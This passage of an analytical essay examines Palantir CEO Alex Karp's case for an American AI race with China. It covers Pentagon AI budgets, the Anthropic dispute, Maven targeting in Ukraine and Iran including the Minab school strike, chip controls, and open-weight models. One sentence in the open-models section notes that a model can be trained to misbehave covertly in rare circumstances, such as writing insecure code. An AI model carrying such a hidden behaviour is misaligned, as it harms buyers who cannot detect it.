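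Karp also complained, as he later did in his book, that too little was spent on AI. He compared the $1.8 billion for AI with the Pentagon's budget request of $842 billion, of which it was about 0.2%. (The book uses the larger national defence budget, which includes nuclear weapons work outside the Pentagon, but the share is still about 0.2%.) He asked for 1%, or $8.42 billion. He warned that the United States otherwise risked falling behind its competitors, weakening its deterrent and losing the next great-power war if deterrence failed. He did not explain why 1% was the right amount or what the extra $6.6 billion would buy.

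Spending has risen since, but the size of the increase depends on what counts as AI. The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2026, published in June 2025, included $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems. That is more than Karp wanted, but most of it was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles, so it is not comparable to his $1.8 billion.

He also wanted Congress to require the Pentagon to buy AI from commercial suppliers whenever they had a product ready, and to buy software from companies that specialize in it. These companies could then act as lead contractors and connect older weapons to new programs. He suggested that established firms could use their security approvals to bring start-ups into government work. All of these proposals would benefit Palantir. Karp did not mention this to the senators, although he had acknowledged his company's stake five months earlier in the 2023 essay.

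The proposals may still be good ones, since Manson has met service members who lock their iPhones away each morning and then work on much worse technology. But her host Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon adviser, warns that a supplier that everything depends on can raise its prices or stop improving its product. A rule that favours commercial software reduces that risk only if the Pentagon can also change suppliers.

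Karp also told the senators that AI could limit harm to civilians by giving a clearer picture of the battlefield, and could help investigators when something went wrong.

### The dispute over Claude

In early 2026 the Pentagon asked AI companies for contracts that allowed it to use their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic would not give up its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", and Anthropic sued. The dispute also involved Karp, because the Pentagon used Claude mainly through Palantir. He told Mathews, "It's our stack that runs the LLMs."

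At a conference in March, Karp warned that if Silicon Valley took away white-collar jobs and also "screw[ed] the military", the result would be "nationalization of our technology". *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company* (Gioino, 2026) reports his reasoning that nationalization would be the one thing left and right agreed on. Karp was predicting this policy, not supporting it. The prediction also suited Palantir, because losing Claude would have forced the company to rebuild parts of its product around other models.

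The government did not need to nationalise any company. It signed a deal with OpenAI, and in June it disclosed in a legal brief that Maven was using Grok, xAI's model, in operations against Iran (Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*). This fits Karp's view that the lasting advantage is in the software around the model. It also weakens his warning about nationalisation, because a government that can replace one company's model with another's has little reason to seize either company.

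### Ukraine: whose software, and at what level?

Karp crossed into Ukraine on foot on 1 June 2022 and offered President Volodymyr Zelensky his software the next day. He thought that together they could "allow David to beat a modern-day Goliath", as Bergengruen reported in TIME. He later claimed that Palantir was responsible for "most of the targeting in Ukraine".

By May 2026 Karp was claiming less. "Parts of that system are us, but a large part was built by them," he told UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet. That week he told the German newspaper Die Welt that Ukrainians wrote and controlled "almost all the code" for air defence and targeting, and that Palantir had no access to it. His audiences may explain some of the difference, since Ukrainians like to hear that they built the system, and Germans, who were declining to buy Palantir's products, worry about depending on an American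 company. Yet he also told Die Welt that Ukraine's forces used Palantir "like an operating system for war", down to individual units.

The little independent reporting on this suggests a smaller role. *Palantir's laboratory* (Events in Ukraine, 2026), published in a newsletter hostile to the company, concludes that commanders use Palantir for higher-level planning while units at the front rely on DELTA, Ukraine's own system. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, is an ally of Karp's, but his account of the cooperation also suggests a smaller role. He lists analysing air attacks, handling large volumes of intelligence, and planning strikes deep inside Russia. He also mentions Brave1 Dataroom, a data platform where more than 100 companies are training over 80 models to detect and intercept aerial targets. His list does not include the ordinary work of aiming drones and artillery along the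 front line.

Early in the war in Ukraine, the US European Command set up a cell that used Maven to find Russian forces and passed their locations to Ukraine. American officers called these locations "points of information" to stay just short of the legal definition of a target. According to Manson, the Ukrainians sometimes acted on a location within seconds of the Americans finding it.

This is the best evidence that the software has an effect. The cell trained its algorithms on the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv, the Ukrainians could act on what it found, and Kyiv did not fall. But Ukraine also had Western weapons and a will to fight that Moscow had underestimated, and the invasion was badly planned. Russia has adapted too. Manson expects each side to make about four million drones in 2026, and neither has won after four years of rapid software updates. Ukraine's experience suggests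 that good software helps a smaller army hold out against a larger one, which is valuable but falls short of defeating it.

### Iran and the school at Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the largest test of Maven so far. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports for Newsweek that the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within about a month. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), citing Reuters, attributes almost all of 13,500 American strikes to Maven. Many of the targets were on lists that analysts had compiled over decades, so on the first day the software probably saved more time in planning strikes than in finding targets.

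One of the strikes on the first day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, though other counts differ slightly.

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the reported causes come from officials who described it to journalists, mainly at Bloomberg. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) summarises them as old intelligence, old satellite pictures and reliance on AI-assisted targeting. The fullest free account of Bloomberg's findings is *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound. By 2017 walls and separate entrances cut it off from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. An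 analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that also describes a missed note and systems that did not share data.

Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%. The team at Central Command, which ran the war, went from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. Officers had minutes for checks that used to take hours, and some of them expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, but it did not.

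Whether AI is to blame is disputed. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former officers believed the compound was a fixed target chosen long in advance, and that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake. Software that compared old and new images might have spotted the playground, and an internet search would have found the school. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) points to earlier disasters, including the American strike that killed at least 42 people at an Afghan medical facility in 2015, before Maven existed. Later reporting suggested the software was more involved. According to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026), Bloomberg found that Maven had recommended the site as a target, though the retired general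 David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People left an error in the records, and a fast system carried it through to a strike while too few people were checking. Better software or a slower process with more staff could have caught the error.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". After the strike it added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers have missed. Adding them is not an admission of fault, and the Pentagon decides which databases to connect to Maven. No published finding shows that Palantir had access to the analyst's note. Still, Karp has told customers and senators for years that the advantage comes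 from connecting scattered data. At Minab the decisive fact was in a database that nobody had connected, which makes it awkward for Palantir to treat the quality of the data as someone else's responsibility.

In early July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had not directly accepted blame or released the findings. The findings were still unreleased on 26 November, although officials had told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. A UN mission has reported that there are grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

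### Speed, accuracy and winning

Nobody seriously doubts that Maven makes targeting faster. Its accuracy is harder to judge, and matters more because faster targeting allows more strikes. If one strike in 1,000 hits the wrong place, 13,000 strikes produce 13 mistakes. An army that uses software to strike ten times as often must cut its error rate by 90% to keep the number of mistakes the same.

Maven's real error rate is unknown, possibly even to the Pentagon. The US military has acknowledged that it unintentionally killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in an air strike in Iraq in 2024. A senior official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting. Airwars, which monitors civilian casualties, reports that the military now says it cannot tell whether any particular strike relied on machine learning. So far, this counts against Karp's promise that AI would help investigators.

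His promise of less harm to civilians has little support so far either. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where it arrived in December 2017. Harm rose, but American strikes also became much more frequent in those years under looser rules, so the software may not have been the cause. Shabibi also describes a 2019 raid in Syria, near which Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed. The commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor says they were farm workers on their way home, but the military rejected his claim. If he is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle but could not show the commander that the people in it were civilians.

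Although Maven could help American leaders choose targets, it could not make Iran give in. The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. His son replaced him, and nine months later Iran was still attacking American forces and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively closed to most oil tankers. In July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, reportedly told Washington that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted". Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

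Besides Vietnam and Reagan's missile shield, Hartung's list of failed "miracle weapons" in Common Dreams includes the "Revolution in Military Affairs", the networked forces and guided bombs of the 1991 Gulf War. He predicts that AI will do no better. The Gulf War is an odd example, because the United States won it quickly. But the aim was only to push an army out of Kuwait, and that army was in open desert. Guided bombs and networks helped much less in the later wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, where the aim was to change how a country was governed. Hartung is therefore too dismissive if he means that military technology has no effect on who wins. His argument is stronger for wars like the one in Iran, where destroying targets was never going to be enough.

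### What this says about a war with China

The Pentagon started Maven because it was worried about China, but neither war closely resembles a war with China. Iran could not stop American forces from hitting thousands of targets, or cut the data links that Maven needs. China has studied those links for years, and it showed in 2007 that it could destroy a satellite. If the data stop arriving, the commander's map goes out of date, and Minab showed why that is dangerous.

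Ukraine's drones are not easy to copy either. Pilots steer many of them by radio, which an enemy can jam, or through a long cable, which Manson says would not work from a ship at sea. The Pentagon therefore wants drones that can find and attack targets on their own. She reports that automatic target recognition has not yet succeeded on these drones, although algorithms could sometimes identify a Chinese destroyer. In one test, an autonomous boat switched modes by accident, overturned the boat towing it and turned towards the captain in the water. Some officials would accept more errors at sea than in a city, reasoning that civilian ships would have had time to leave.

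The technology would at least suit the aim of defending Taiwan. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, has described filling the Taiwan Strait with drones to hold off an invasion for about a month while more forces arrive and diplomats work. This is much closer to saving Kyiv than to subduing Iran, because the defenders would only have to stop ships, not change a government. But China is unlikely to have the trouble Russia had in 2022 building its own battlefield software. Manson says that China already gets through its innovation cycles much faster than the United States, and that speed would be an advantage in a war where both sides constantly update their software.

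## What has the argument meant for business with China, chip exports and open AI models?

Palantir turned China's government away as a customer years before Karp began talking about an AI race. The company has since sided with supporters of open AI models, which anyone can download, in a dispute that also covers Chinese models. Karp has said little about whether American companies should sell advanced chips to China.

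### What Palantir refuses to sell

Palantir filed its *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2020), a required disclosure to investors, on 25 August 2020, about a month before its shares began trading. The company wrote that it did not consider any sales to the Chinese Communist Party, did not host its platforms in China and limited access to them there. It said it did this to protect its intellectual property, defend privacy and civil liberties, and keep data secure. It listed the policy as a business risk because avoiding "this large potential market" might slow its growth and help competitors who were willing to work there. Palantir's annual report for 2025, its *Form 10-K*, repeats the passage word for word.

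The wording is narrower than the ban on every company based in China that some press accounts describe. It names the party, which covers the government the party runs and presumably state-owned companies, but it contains no rule about private Chinese manufacturers. Elsewhere in both documents, Palantir writes that it "generally" avoids customers whose positions or actions conflict with its mission to support "Western liberal democracy and its strategic allies". That gives Palantir grounds to refuse a private Chinese company, and the phrase about avoiding a large market suggests that it usually would, but the wording leaves the decision to Palantir.

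Palantir's policy is also vague about multinational companies. A German carmaker with a factory in Shanghai, for example, would have to keep Palantir's software on servers outside China. Its engineers in Shanghai might still be able to log in, because Palantir limits access from China without ruling it out. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Palantir waves the flag and embraces its U.S. government roots* (2020) likewise reported, based on the filing, that Palantir would not provide "unfettered access" there. What those engineers could see or do is not public. Palantir's human rights policy refers to "countries where we will not operate" but names none.

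Anthropic's rule is clearer than Palantir's. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*, it refuses to sell to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by entities in China or another country it considers adversarial, wherever the subsidiary is located. An outsider with access to ownership records could check whether a company is barred. Palantir's rule depends on what counts as working with the party, which is hard to define in a country where many private companies have party committees.

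Palantir was firmer about adversaries in general in its 2020 filing. It wrote that some companies work with both the United States and its adversaries, but "We do not." Taken literally, that would also rule out work with Russia and Iran, which Karp counts among the adversaries. But the statement names no adversary, and the passage about forgone growth concerns only China.

### Should America sell China the chips?

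American chip controls are meant to slow China by limiting how much computing it can do. A training run that takes 100 days on 100,000 chips would take about 400 days on 25,000, if everything else scaled evenly. With fewer chips, China can also run fewer copies of a finished model. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, and the rules also cover foreign factories that rely on American technology. China has responded by designing its own chips, renting computers abroad, writing more efficient software and, in some cases, smuggling. The United States has since loosened the limits. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a powerful chip from its previous generation, if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review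 such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits under that decision. The controls have not kept China far behind in released models. By December 2026 its best open-weight model trailed the best closed ones by about three months, though the gap might have been smaller without the controls.

Karp has said little in public about chip sales, though he believes that either America or China will win the AI race. He came closest to a general rule in November 2021, when he told CNBC that a company working in China or another adversarial country "should disclose it and defend it", as NBC Washington reported. He added that companies should work wherever they could "ethically justify" it. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, had recently argued the opposite, that companies have a responsibility to "do business in as many places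 as we can" because trade promotes peace.

Karp's test is milder than Palantir's own policy. Nvidia could pass it by selling chips to China openly and giving its reasons, as it does when it argues that Chinese developers should keep depending on American technology. Karp made the remark before the chip controls existed and before he described AI as a race with one winner, so it may not reflect his current view, though he has not publicly replaced it.

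Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has been more direct about China, arguing in the Wall Street Journal in October 2025 that it is already waging economic war. That premise doesn't settle whether to sell China the scarcest input for AI. Selling it looks like supplying an enemy, but a country fighting an economic war might also want its opponent to depend on its products. The article is evidence of Sankar's views and can't fill the gap in Karp's record.

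Karp told CNBC in March 2026 that the AI revolution is American down to the chips. This is wrong if he meant that the chips are built in the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, mainly in Taiwan. South Korean companies supply much of the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and a Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Some production has moved to the United States. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona, but the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory.

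The West, as Karp defines it when he lists its members, has a strong position in chips, but America alone has a much weaker one. This matters for his argument because export controls work only if Taiwan, the Netherlands and others cooperate, and a war over Taiwan could cut off America's own supply.

### Why Palantir defends open models

In July 2026 Palantir urged the Trump administration not to ban open-weight models. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, was worried that Chinese ones might be built with technology from American laboratories. One way to do this is distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions, records the answers and trains a cheaper model to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't need to steal the original model's weights and saves much of the cost of working out how to produce such answers.

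If that is how Chinese laboratories keep up, American companies are paying for part of China's progress. Karp warned about second movers in January 2025, after DeepSeek's success. Open weights seem to make the problem worse, because an American laboratory that publishes a model gives it to Chinese engineers on the same terms as everyone else. Open release is hard to reconcile with the call in Karp's book for America to "retain exclusive control" of the most sophisticated battlefield AI.

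Karp replied mainly by talking about customers. He said in an interview, reported in Fox Business' *Palantir CEO warns US against Europe's AI regulation path*, that open-weight models suited Palantir's customers and sometimes performed better than the leading closed ones. Many customers, he said, were "enraged" because they felt "token maxed", meaning they were paying for ever more tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for, without getting enough in return. Others worried about "transferring the value of my business to someone else". He said these complaints were slowing adoption in America, and that he did not object to closed models as such.

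The point about control is good, because a customer that holds a model's weights can store its data on its own machines and keep using the model after a quarrel like the Pentagon's with Anthropic. The point about money is plausible but depends on the job. A free model still needs chips, electricity and engineers, and a weaker model that makes more mistakes can cost more overall than a good one.

Neither point answers Bessent's question about where the technology came from. A better answer is that an American ban would do little to stop distillation. Chinese developers could go on copying, and companies in other countries could go on using the results, while American companies lost a cheap option. The laboratories could do more to stop it by detecting and blocking the accounts that collect answers in bulk. A ban could still be worthwhile because a developer can train a model to behave badly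 in rare circumstances, for instance by writing insecure code, and a buyer may not notice. Running the model on a private server keeps data from leaking but does not remove such a flaw.

The effect of a ban would therefore depend largely on whether it covered all open-weight models or only Chinese ones, and whether it applied to everyone or only to sensitive government work. Also in July 2026, Palantir agreed with Nvidia to build government systems on Nvidia's open models. An agency using these models gets the control that Karp praises without relying on a Chinese developer. Palantir could accept a ban on Chinese models in military systems and keep this business, although its commercial customers would lose some choice if the ban extended to them.

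Karp can also reconcile open models with the race, but only by being clearer about what winning means. His defence of open models fits a race to put AI to use in factories and armies. Cheap models that anyone can adapt will help with that, and America's advantage will lie in its data, its software and the skill of the people using them. But the book's "exclusive control" fits a different goal, denying China the best models, and publishing the weights of a model close to the best would work against it.

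Karp told Fox Business that the country would "end up having to regulate AI", and that the question was who would do it, whether they understood it and whether it was done "in a way where we win". He rejected having no rules, and cited Europe as the example of too many, complaining that it was looking for ways to keep out companies like Palantir. He was offering a test for judging rules more than proposing any. A rule against Chinese models could pass or fail that test, depending on what the regulator meant by winning.

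### Does Palantir's interest discredit the argument?

Palantir makes money from the policies Karp recommends. In April 2026, Eliot Higgins, who runs the investigative website Bellingcat, called Palantir's 22 points the public ideology of "a company whose revenue depends on the politics it's advocating", as quoted in *Palantir posts mini-manifesto denouncing inclusivity and ‘regressive’ cultures*. Karp had acknowledged the company's stake in his 2023 essay. Before that, he had said that "bad times are good for Palantir", a remark recalled by Marquardt (2022) in *Peter Thiel’s surveillance firm warns the world ‘significantly underestimates’ the risk*.

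The company's accounts support part of the charge. In the third quarter of 2026, customers in the United States supplied $1.937 billion of Palantir's $2.313 billion in revenue, or 84%, compared with 74% in 2025 as a whole. But not all American revenue is military. Governments of all countries supplied 54% of Palantir's revenue in 2025, and businesses supplied the rest. Many of those businesses would buy software to run a factory or a hospital regardless of relations between the United States and China.

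Palantir has a less obvious interest in open models. Its AI platform runs both open and commercial models, so it gains when models become cheap and interchangeable. If a customer will pay at most $10 million a year for a working system and the model costs $4 million, at most $6 million is left for the platform. If an open model cuts that cost to $1 million, up to $9 million is left. Companies that sell closed models gain when the government bans their free competitors. Nvidia sells chips for both kinds of model, so it also has a financial interest in the dispute.

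Palantir's refusal to work with China looks like evidence on the other side, since it appears to cost the company money. It is impossible to say how much. The company's 2020 estimate of its potential market, $119 billion, left out institutions in places where it had chosen not to sell. Chinese demand seems real. On the February 2026 earnings call, Fortune reported, Karp named China and parts of the Middle East as places where advanced AI platforms were being adopted, sometimes widely. Refusing to sell may protect Palantir's code, but it doesn't stop a competitor from copying its methods, which interest Chinese officials. According to Trivium China's *NDA studies Palantir for China’s data playbook* (2026), the National Data Administration held a lecture on 15 May about learning from the "Palantir phenomenon", which its director and all four of his deputies attended.

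As a rough upper limit, Chinese customers might have brought in as much as all of Palantir's other foreign customers combined, which would have added $376 million, or about 16%, to its third-quarter revenue. Palantir would have lost more than it gained if selling to China had cost it a fifth of its American revenue. Such a loss is plausible for a company that supplies targeting software to the Pentagon, and Beijing would probably never have trusted a company with early CIA funding anyway. Mike Hermus, a former technology chief at the Department of Homeland Security, told The Philadelphia Inquirer in 2020 that government work was "where their bread is buttered" for many companies that displayed their patriotism, and that such displays were common among companies that relied on it.

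So the refusal may have cost Palantir little, or even paid for itself, which makes it weak evidence of sacrifice but better evidence of consistency. Palantir put the refusal in writing when it was much smaller and had just lost $580 million in a year, and has kept the same wording for more than five years. Karp has also sometimes argued for caution when alarm would have suited his company. In a May 2022 letter to shareholders, he warned that the world was underestimating the danger of nuclear conflict in eastern Europe and wrote that intervention must be "balanced against the risk of further escalation".

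Karp's stake in the claim that America must race reduces how much anyone should learn from hearing him make it, though even a large stake does not make a claim false. Suppose there is a 95% chance that Karp would make the claim if it were true and a 90% chance if it were false. Hearing him make it should then multiply the odds that it is true by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. For a disinterested expert with an 80% chance of making the claim if it were true and a 20% chance if it were false, the factor is 4. Karp's confidence should therefore count for very little, and his reasons need to be checked against sources that do not share his stake.

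Karp's commercial interest deserves more suspicion when he moves from describing a danger to recommending a remedy. Even if China is a serious rival in AI, it does not follow that the Pentagon must buy commercial software first, as he asked the Senate to require, or that customers need a platform like Palantir's to use an open model. Those recommendations may be right, but they need their own evidence, such as open competitions against other suppliers and results that outsiders can inspect.
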